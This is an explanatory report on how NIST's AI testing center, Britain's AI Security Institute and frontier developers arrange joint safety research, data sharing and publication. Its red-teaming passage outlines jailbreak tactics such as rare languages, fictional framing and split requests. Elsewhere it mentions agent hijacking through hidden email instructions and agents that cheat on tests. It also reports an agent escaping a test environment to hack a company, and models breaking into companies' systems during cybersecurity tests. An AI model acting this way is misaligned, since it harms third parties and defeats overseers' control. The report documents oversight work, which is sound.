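# Joint AI safety research between NIST and AI developers: research topics, data sharing and publication

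## The institutes, the developers and why they do research together

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards body, part of the Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has been building a joint research program on artificial intelligence (AI) safety with developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. The main developers are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. NIST does much of this work through a small testing center, which this report calls the US center because it has had three official names in three years. NIST also runs a consortium of more than 280 organizations that have signed a common research contract with it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, works with the same companies and often with the US center.

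No law requires developers to take part. They choose to give NIST early access to some of their most valuable property, even though it can neither fine them nor block a release. NIST's purpose partly explains why they do so.

### What a standards body does

Most of NIST's work has nothing to do with AI. The services menu on its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017, given its present title in 2026), includes calibration, official time, weights and measures, and "standard reference materials". Reference materials show how NIST can be useful without giving orders. For example, NIST measures the lead content of a batch of powdered soil, certifies the figure and sells the powder in jars. A soil-testing laboratory doesn't have to buy a jar, but if it does, it can test the powder with its own instrument and compare the result with the certified figure. If the instrument is off, the laboratory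 finds out before its clients do. Two laboratories that both get the certified figure also have some reason to trust each other's results.

NIST took the same approach to AI at first. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2023) described as a voluntary resource to help organizations manage the risks of their systems. The framework offers advice on how to organize the work, but AI still has nothing like the jar of soil. Experts have no agreed way to show that a model is dangerous, or that the measures meant to contain it work. President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Three years later, NIST is still drafting some of the basics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated November 24, asks for comments on a draft guide to measuring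 "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.) The comment period runs until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's news list.

The gap is wider for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that even booking a flight has no standard safety test. The older method was to check whether the agent booked the right flight. Kapoor said an agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads through every step will notice.

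### How testers examine a model

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. A developer might give the US center access a few weeks before launch, and the center's staff might then give the model fifty hacking tasks on a closed practice network and count how many it completes. If it completes far more than the previous model did, the developer still has time to add protections or delay the release. By May 2026 the center had finished more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

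Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, a developer trains its model to refuse when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. If the refusal fails, a filter (often a second, smaller model that reads the conversation) can cut off the answer. If the user keeps trying, the developer can close the account.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. If a model refuses a request about the nerve agent, a red-teamer might ask again in a rarely used language, place the request in a scene from a novel, or split it into twenty questions that each look like chemistry homework. The red-teamer reports any method that works to the developer, who can then try to fix the weakness.

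Safeguards make it harder to find out what a model can do. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may be unable to answer them, or it may be able to answer in detail but have been trained to refuse. So testers sometimes ask for a helpful-only model, a version with some or all of the refusal training removed. That version answers the question, and a chemist can judge whether the recipe would work.

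None of this amounts to proof. A score on a capability test is only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a better prompt or better tools might have got more out of it. Red-teaming, by contrast, can make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts on a filter and all of them fail, that rules out only a success rate above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.003)^1000 is roughly 0.05. An attack that works once in 400 tries could still exist, and a criminal with a script can make that many tries in an afternoon. The calculation also assumes that real attackers will try the same sorts of things as the testers, so it may understate the risk. A standards body exists to settle questions such as how many attempts are enough, who should make them and with what tools, and it needs access to real models to do so.

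### The US center's names and mandates

The center's official name has changed twice, and each name came with a statement of what the government wanted from it.

- November 1, 2023: the US AI Safety Institute. The government announced it at the UK's AI Safety Summit, days after Biden's order. Its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for AI. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.
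- June 3, 2025: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change and a new mandate in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs.
- Autumn 2026: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change most likely fell between September 29 and October 12.

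That last window starts with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on September 29. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their reports, websites and letters, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Reuters was using the new name by October 12, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The consortium had already dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, when it became the NIST AI Consortium, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

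The biggest change, at least on paper, came with the 2025 mandate. In 2023 NIST had talked of safe and trustworthy systems, privacy and "impacted communities", and wanted consortium members with expertise in responsible AI and the social side of technology. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" carried out "under the guise of national security" and told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave the center work that has little to do with the safety of American models: assessing the AI systems of US adversaries, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Tom's Hardware judged that the core function had stayed largely the same despite the change of rhetoric. That seems fair for the testing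 of models, but the new mandate dropped fairness, privacy and similar concerns.

By contrast, the 2026 mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the partner in standards work, while the current one mentions only "NIST staff". The center has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in. Reuters wrote in October, citing The Information, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

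The center has never been a regulator under any of its names. The Associated Press compared it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards that manufacturers must meet. The US center can test a model when a company provides it, but has no power to impose requirements. In May 2025, a week before the renaming, Lutnick told an audience at an awards ceremony that companies want somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A year later, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that expressly disclaims any authority to demand a license or advance clearance for a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening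 Cybersecurity Defenses*. The center's own legal footing is also weak, since some members of Congress had drafted bills to write it into law but none had passed as of May 2026.

### The British counterpart

UK AISI was also set up in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff build tests, run them on models and publish research. It is not a standards body. The British Standards Institution writes Britain's national standards, and the National Physical Laboratory is responsible for measurement. UK AISI is not a regulator either, so its access to models also depends on the companies' consent.

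UK AISI has a much larger budget than the US center, so it can run many more experiments. The Associated Press puts the US center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The US center, however, is part of NIST, which can turn a good experiment into a guideline that industry already knows how to use. The two have been partners from early on. When the US institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to give the companies feedback on their models "in close collaboration" with the British, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

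### What each side brings and what it wants

The developers have the models and the engineers who know how the models were trained. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only the finished product with its safeguards on. In its 2023 call for consortium members, NIST asked for models, data, infrastructure and space to host visiting researchers.

Governments have knowledge that a company cannot get by hiring experts. A developer's biologists can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen agrees with the textbooks, but they are less likely to know which practical step defeated a past weapons program, and so which advice would most help a future one. Some of that knowledge is classified. The US center leads only unclassified evaluations, but its mandate includes coordinating with the agencies that hold classified knowledge, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security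 and the intelligence agencies. A government tester also has no product to sell, so a good result from one carries more weight than a company's own. The US center's neutrality has limits, however, because its mandate also includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, and it may therefore be reluctant to announce that an American model is dangerous.

In return, the government mostly wants early warning of dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into hospital networks, for example, the government wants to know while there are still weeks to prepare. It also wants practice, because NIST cannot write a credible guide to testing frontier models without having tested some.

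The developers' motives are harder to document, and some of what follows is inferred from their conduct. They get free expert attention to their weak points and a single office in Washington to talk to (the mandate describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact"). They may also get some protection from harsher rules. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, and a company that already submits to voluntary tests can argue that mandatory ones are unnecessary. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't want testing only for show. Trade groups were also friendly to the 2025 overhaul. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance told CIO Dive that the group looked forward to sharing what it had learned with CAISI.

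Anthropic's case suggests that the technical work has value apart from politics. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were soon in court. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. The dispute did affect the center's leadership, however. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity and moved across the country to become its director that spring, but was out of the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his connection to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. Most of the people who best understand these models have worked for the companies that make them, so a center that wants both expertise and distance from industry will keep having this problem.

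Developers can also have their models evaluated outside government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms as a check on their companies, though a developer can limit what such a firm sees or stop working with it. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders. The best answer is probably that government can contribute classified knowledge, which no private firm can offer freely, although this is also the kind of help the public can learn least about.

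## The agreements that govern joint research

Most of NIST's joint work on AI takes place under one of two kinds of agreement. Consortium members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under US law between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Developers that let the US center test their models sign a looser agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding (MOU). An MOU sets out what two parties intend to do together and is usually not legally binding.

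Microsoft, Google and OpenAI belong to the consortium, according to MeriTalk, and all three also have their own testing agreements with the center. An OpenAI engineer could discuss test design with other consortium members under the CRADA, and also help the center examine an unreleased model under OpenAI's own agreement. The two agreements could have different rules on who owns the results and who may hear about them.

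### The consortium contract

NIST announced the consortium on November 2, 2023, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), cites two main sources of authority. The first, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a laboratory can put staff, equipment and services into a joint project but can't give its partner money. The second, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, gives NIST its mission in AI standards. Organizations that can't legally sign a CRADA may join under a separate agreement if NIST allows it. That presumably covers other federal agencies, because a CRADA needs a partner from outside the federal government.

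NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium grew to more than 280 members. NIST posted an evaluation copy of the December 2023 contract, which let applicants read the terms before committing.

Under those terms, each member agrees only to make reasonable efforts to carry out a shared research plan. A university that promises a set of test questions and then finds that its method doesn't work hasn't broken the contract, provided it made a serious attempt. Members do the research in working groups, but NIST has the final say, so it can keep a test even if most of the group wants to drop it. Most standards bodies instead decide by vote or rough consensus.

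The annual fee is $1,000. If 280 members paid, NIST would collect $280,000 a year, less than 3% of the US center's $10 million allocation. The fee can't be meant to pay for much research, though it might discourage organizations that only want to be listed as members.

The contract's treatment of inventions is more unusual. Under 3710a, a laboratory must give a company that signs an ordinary CRADA the option of an exclusive license, in an agreed field of use, to any invention that the laboratory's employees make or help to make in the joint work. For many companies, that option is a large part of the appeal. Consortium members instead agree to give inventions to the public domain. If a NIST statistician and a startup's engineer work out a new way to tell whether a model has memorized the answers to a test, the startup's rivals can use it for free, whereas under an ordinary CRADA the startup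 could take an exclusive license and charge them to use it.

This arrangement suits a project with so many members. When there are several partners, the law requires them to share the licensing option, and an "exclusive" license split among 280 organizations would be worth very little. A measurement method is also most useful when everyone uses it, which a patent would discourage. But the arrangement also gives a company with a valuable idea a good reason not to share it. NIST will probably find it easier to get members' general expertise through the consortium than their best unpublished methods.

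The contract also has clauses on confidential information and publication. As a CRADA, it is binding in a way that most MOUs are not, but a member can leave on 30 days' notice.

### Clause 4.6 and results on specific models

Under clause 4.6 of the contract, results on specific models that have national security implications fall outside the consortium. For example, a working group might design a test of fifty hacking tasks as part of its ordinary consortium work. If a new model then completed forty-five of the tasks, that score would fall outside the consortium. If NIST shared it with the group, the developer's competitors and staff at dozens of other organizations would learn of it, and any of them could reveal that the model is a good hacking tool before the developer had addressed the problem.

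The clause leaves such results to separate agreements, which for the large developers are the ones they have signed with the US center. This division is sensible, but it means outsiders can read the contract only for the less sensitive work on general methods. NIST and each developer negotiate between themselves the terms for the findings that matter most for public safety.

The clause seems to leave some results on named models within the consortium's scope. For instance, a finding that a particular model gives worse career advice to women has no obvious bearing on national security. But in practice NIST has since ruled out more than the clause does. The contract's 2026 amendment contains the only description of the consortium that members may give in public, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

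### The 2026 amendment

NIST renamed the consortium on May 29, 2026, and widened its scope to include innovation and AI adoption. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but NIST announced that they must sign an amendment to their CRADAs. In that day's Federal Register notice, however, NIST (2026) wrote only that it might ask them to sign. By late July it had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active CRADA, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. That wording suggests the consortium had done little for some time before then.

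The amendment limits what members can say in public. A member may describe its role only in a fixed paragraph that NIST supplies. It can repost NIST's announcements and publish an opinion article about the consortium after sending the draft to NIST for clearance. NIST promises "appropriate action" if a member goes beyond the approved wording.

Part of this is reasonable, since fixed wording stops a startup from presenting its membership as NIST's approval of its product. But NIST could have prevented that with a much narrower rule against claiming endorsement. A member that thinks its working group has chosen a bad test apparently has to show NIST the criticism before publishing it. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The current joining page omits that promise, and NIST offers the CRADA template there to "qualifying applicants" and the complete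 list of activities to members.

NIST also requires each organization to name everyone who contributes, including people who help only briefly and never deal with NIST. Someone new can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. If a member's engineer wants a colleague to spend an afternoon checking data, the amendment may take longer than the check. The rule lets NIST know who has had access to the work, which matters more now that the institute encourages organizations outside the United States to apply.

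The consortium may now also include national security research. NIST and eligible members can pursue it in separate groups, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the Federal Register notice. NIST alone decides who takes part, and extra security requirements apply. This doesn't have to conflict with clause 4.6, since a group could, for example, study how to test for knowledge of biological weapons without holding results on any particular model. But two organizations with the same membership may have access to quite different work.

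The fee may no longer apply. PolicyRisk describes joining as free, and the joining page lists expertise, models, data, infrastructure and meeting space as requested contributions but doesn't mention money.

### The US center's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an MOU with the US center in August 2024. NIST announced that the center would receive major new models before and after their public release, and that the two sides would research how to evaluate and reduce risks. The center was less than a year old, and an MOU let it start work before settling every question of ownership and liability.

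NIST gave more detail in March 2026, in slides for a meeting with its advisory committee. NIST (2026) listed what the center gets from an MOU:

- privileged access to models before and after deployment;
- confidential sharing of evaluation results, so that developers can improve their safeguards and the center can improve its methods;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that the center's staff can jailbreak a model (get past its safeguards) and look for security flaws.

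The waiver may matter most in legal terms. Developers' terms of service typically forbid customers to attack a model or get around its protections. Without a waiver, a government tester who tried to jailbreak a model would be breaking those terms, and the developer could close the account. The waiver also makes the legal weakness of an MOU less of a problem, because a developer that has given written permission for an attack would find it hard to complain about that attack later, even if nothing else in the document binds it. The developer could still withdraw its permission for future attacks.

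The center uses different agreements for the organizations that help it build tests. The slides list CRADAs and "DTAs" (probably data transfer agreements) with METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents), the data company Scale AI, the research organization RAND, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and several others. The agreements give the center access to private benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that their makers don't release publicly so that developers can't train models on them. The center also gets company data that helps it track the spread of AI, and it can share benchmarks it has improved.

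The center often has a firmer contract with a test's supplier than with the developer whose model is tested. One likely reason is that the supplier of a secret test has to hand over a copy and wants enforceable limits on what happens to it, whereas a developer can often keep its model on its own servers and cut off access if it is unhappy.

The same slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could be read in two ways. (GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.) If there were three MOUs with AI companies, plus others with UK AISI and GSA, then a third company must have signed without an announcement, because the publicly known agreements with developers at that point were with Anthropic and OpenAI. If there were three MOUs in total, NIST must have been counting kinds of partner instead of documents, because two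 companies, UK AISI and GSA make four. GSA does seem to be a partner in its own right, since Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the center had partnered with it that March on ways to evaluate AI systems. Because the count remains ambiguous, the slide is weak evidence for an unannounced third developer.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST called the new ones "agreements" rather than MOUs, so their exact legal form is uncertain.

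The 2024 and 2026 announcements describe a similar exchange of models for expert feedback, but the purpose has shifted. In 2024 NIST wrote about safe and trustworthy AI and about working with the British, while in 2026 it wrote about national security and helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The newer agreements support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from other parts of government to take part. Those evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the center chairs. A developer that signed in 2024 to get help from a small team at NIST may now also be dealing with several security agencies.

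NIST also described the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI. That could save both sides from renegotiating whenever a new kind of model appears, but it could also leave a developer's duties vague. Neither announcement includes a duration, a notice period or any consequence for a company that breaks its agreement.

### Meta and the White House accord

In June the government was pressing Meta to share its models for review, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Meta was still working through the details and hoped to sign an agreement soon. Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it wrote in May that every major US frontier lab took part in the government's testing.

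Meta has since signed the White House's AI accord, but signing that separate document doesn't show that a company has agreed to government testing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six signatories agreed at a meeting on December 3, 2026 to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and set minimum standards for their internal controls. A company could do this without giving the US center access to any of its models. The lists of companies also differ. Meta and Nvidia were at the meeting, while Microsoft, which has an agreement with the center, was not among the six.

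### The British and Japanese memoranda

DSIT, the British government department that runs UK AISI, has published the full text of a comparable document, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The memorandum lasts for 36 months from the last signature. It is voluntary and not legally binding, creates no financial commitments, and does not affect any binding agreements between the two sides.

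Only one of the British text's three main parts covers AI security. Google DeepMind will do joint research with UK AISI on safety, security and society's resilience to AI, and share information about signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging risks. It will also give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The text doesn't define priority access, so Google could claim to have kept to the wording whether it provided a model two months or two days before launch, and with or without its safeguards. The full text gives hardly more detail about how the testing works than the American press releases do, but it is much clearer about its own legal status.

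The rest of the memorandum is about public services and science. Google will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, try to build a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. This is delicate for DSIT, which is discussing possible purchases from a company whose models its own institute tests. The memorandum rules out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in future procurement, but it isn't binding, so procurement law has to provide the real protection. The term still has some value for research, because it gives Google's engineers an assurance that cooperating with UK AISI, or refusing to, won't affect the company's sales to government.

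The British memorandum also bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. If UK AISI wanted to study how real people use Gemini for medical advice, for example, priority access to the model wouldn't be enough. The two sides would need a data-sharing agreement before Google could pass on conversations that identified anyone.

Japan's agreement with Anthropic is more modest. They signed a memorandum of cooperation on October 29, 2025, according to *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a summary by the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute. They agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of their models, and to explore tools and benchmarks that other countries could also use. The summary describes sharing methods but doesn't mention access to models, so the agreement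 looks more like the NIST consortium than the US center's MOUs.

### Whether a company can walk away

All of these arrangements depend on the developer's continued consent, so a company can withdraw when the results are unwelcome. For example, if the US center received a model four weeks before launch and found in the second week that it could guide a beginner through an attack on a water utility, the developer might fix the problem. It might also cut off the center's access and launch on schedule. The center would then have completed only half its testing and would still be bound by its promise of confidentiality.

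The developer could make the testing much weaker without leaving the agreement. It could supply its next model three days before launch, or supply only the version with full safeguards. The agreement would still be in force, and the public would have no way to tell that the testing had changed.

American law does little to prevent this. Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity, signed on June 2, 2026, gives officials up to 30 days to assess a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners, but the arrangement is voluntary, as Quartz reported.

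The usual argument for voluntary agreements is that companies share more when they aren't required to share anything. A law would need to define in advance what developers must hand over, and their lawyers would make sure they handed over only that. Engineers would also be guarded with testers whose reports could lead to fines. NIST reports that, under the present agreements, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. They also waive their terms of service so that government staff can attack those models. Engineers who expect useful feedback have a reason to point testers to the part of the system that worries the company most.

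This is a good argument for voluntary research, but it doesn't show that compulsory access has to be shallow. American bank examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs, and they see a great deal that banks would never volunteer. Congress could also require developers to provide models without safeguards. A stronger argument is that Congress hasn't done so, and a center with $10 million a year would struggle to enforce such a law, so for now it would get very little access if developers didn't volunteer it.

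The developers' conduct supports the objection less than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI could have let their agreements lapse when the administration wanted new terms, but both renegotiated, Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Such embarrassing incidents gave any company that wanted to avoid government testers good reason to keep its distance, but OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing.

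OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for its request. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had just asked the company to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, and a House committee wanted a briefing from its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI probably preferred dealing with a technical center that can't issue fines. Refusing the government can also hurt a company, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. So the developers may be staying in the agreements partly because leaving would look bad or invite retaliation. That pressure makes a sudden withdrawal less likely, but it could disappear if the administration or public opinion changes.

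Voluntary agreements seem a good way for governments to learn how to test models but a poor protection against a company determined to release a dangerous one. NIST could reduce that weakness while keeping the agreements voluntary by asking developers that sign to let the center finish any evaluation it has begun and to give notice before they leave. The consortium's contract already has a 30-day notice period for much less sensitive work. Thirty days is also the longest review window under the June order, so the same notice period in a developer's agreement could cover an entire pre-release test. Some developers might respond by sharing less or signing later, and NIST would have to judge whether the extra certainty was worth it.

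Publishing the basic terms would be easier. The British memorandum, for example, has a public end date, so anyone can check around December 2028 whether Google and the British government have renewed it.

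## How research topics are chosen

The agreements settle how a government institute and a company will work together, but most leave the choice of topics open. In the United States, the White House sets broad priorities, and NIST turns them into projects for its own staff or for the consortium. An institute and a company can also pick topics between themselves, as UK AISI and Google DeepMind did in December 2025.

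### Tasks from the White House

In 2025 Lutnick told the US center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a term the Commerce Department didn't define. It presumably means risks that a tester can show in an experiment now. If a model breaks into a practice network, the tester has a log of the attack, but nobody could show in a week of testing that chatbots are reducing trust in the news. Lutnick introduced his three examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) with "such as", which leaves some room for other risks, and NIST has kept those two words in the center's current mandate.

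The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, is much more specific. NIST counted more than 90 recommended actions in it, of which more than 25 name NIST. According to the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the main research tasks for NIST and the center are to:

- test frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction;
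- test adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points;
- develop the science of measuring AI models, and write guidelines that other federal agencies can use for their own tests;
- help American developers protect their models from hackers and insiders, and write security standards for the most sensitive data centers;
- measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture;
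- consider turning a NIST program on deepfakes into a guideline and benchmark for forensic examiners;
- help the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, with a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack.

The White House also asked NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as upcoming.

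The White House justifies testing American models by pointing to foreign competition. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, an adversary will probably soon have any dangerous ability found in an American model. This rationale needn't change the tests much, because a set of hacking tasks works the same way whether the official who ordered it is worried about China or about safety in general.

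Some of the work also serves the developers' own interests. In March 2026 NIST was planning guidelines on "anti-distillation practices". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another model, usually a better one. A rival that does this at scale can get much of the benefit of a developer's work for little money. Guidelines that make copying harder might protect the public, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but developers would want them for commercial reasons anyway.

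The plan probably leaves the center's scientists more freedom than the list suggests. They published their first experiments on agent hijacking in January 2025, six months before the plan came out. (An attacker might, for example, hide instructions in an email that an AI agent will read and follow.) In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed both the hijacking work and research on agents that cheat on tests under the plan's request for a science of measuring models. Almost any experiment on evaluation would fit there, so staff can probably pursue many of their own ideas if they can connect them to a line in the plan.

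### From "safety" to "security" and "measurement"

The official American vocabulary changed in steps between March 2025 and May 2026. First, in a new agreement for the AI Safety Institute's research partners, NIST stopped asking for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and introduced a priority on "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED article. Fairness and ideological bias are separate subjects. A fairness researcher might check whether a model rejects more loan applications from women than from men with the same income, while "ideological bias" usually refers to a political slant in a model's answers. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the directive had begun to reach government scientists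 and their outside partners.

"Safety" was removed from the center's name in June 2025, and its new mandate emphasized security. The consortium kept the word in its name until May 2026, when NIST announced that it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption".

Measurement was already a goal in 2023, when NIST's notice said the agency wanted the consortium to build "a new measurement science" to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The White House repeated most of that sentence in the Action Plan, but changed the purpose to "to promote the development of AI". NIST then used almost the same wording as the Action Plan in its 2026 notice. The consortium's stated method has therefore stayed the same, but the government has removed the commitment to safe and responsible AI that the method was meant to serve.

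The list of expertise NIST wants from members changed in a similar way. The 2023 list had 17 entries. By October 2026, NIST had dropped seven of them: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, teamwork between people and AI, socio-technical methods and fairness. It had added one, security vulnerabilities. Explainability, governance and economic analysis stayed on the list.

Britain made a similar change slightly earlier. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

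### The consortium's working groups, old and new

The consortium's agenda followed the White House under Biden too. Its original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. NIST (2024) said in its June slides that the groups were meant to help carry out Biden's executive order.

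Consortium members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a template that companies could use to report how they manage risk, work on testing models for chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of how well safeguards protect models that companies offer as an online service. NIST's account lists these topics but gives almost none of the members' findings. When the consortium reappeared in 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said the agency had published no record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, which was too strong given the published account of the Maryland meeting.

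The reorganized consortium has six task groups, each with its own product or purpose:

- **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.** This group will write "zero drafts", which are early but thorough versions of standards, for private standards bodies to develop further. The standards are meant to help people check whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
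- **Annotation for AI risks and validity.** This group will support a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in an existing NIST program called ARIA.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods.** This group will produce a ranked set of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- **Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL).** This group will look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It will work with IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to make language models more useful to intelligence analysts.
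- **Documentation cards.** This group will produce standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security.** This group will share new approaches to measuring and evaluating models in those fields.

One of the original five groups studied evaluation, which is now part of most of the six. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have separate groups, although BENGAL covers vulnerability to attack. Bias and misinformation also remain topics in BENGAL. The White House wants NIST to remove the word "misinformation" from its general advice to organizations, but false statements are still a serious problem for an intelligence analyst who uses a model to summarize intercepted messages.

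Most of the groups continue work NIST had already started. NIST's March slides show that it had released outlines of zero drafts on testing and on documentation before it announced the groups. The annotation group supports an existing program, and the chemical and biological group is a restart. The evaluation methods group seems to have the least fixed agenda, so a member with a new idea probably has the best chance there.

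NIST has a longer list of areas that the consortium might move into. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the list includes privacy engineering, cybersecurity, authenticating digital content, monitoring AI systems after release, healthcare, energy and agriculture. The White House used the last three as examples in the Action Plan. NIST says on its joining page that it chose the areas of application according to "current domestic priorities", and that activities may change when the government's priorities do.

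### Why NIST restarted the chemical and biological group

NIST has explained the restart only briefly, saying that members should share insights on new ways to measure and evaluate models. Any other reasons have to be inferred, but the group fits the center's mandate better than the other five do. The White House also asked the center to build national security evaluations with research institutions as well as security agencies.

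The group's earlier work suggests what it might do. By December 2024 it had divided the problem into assessing what a model can do, working out who might misuse it and how, and designing evaluations. Each part needs different expertise. A virologist might know that beginners usually fail because their cell cultures die, rather than because they can't find a protocol. A threat analyst might know whether anyone likely to attempt an attack would get as far as growing cells. A test designer could then replace a quiz on published protocols with questions about rescuing a failed culture.

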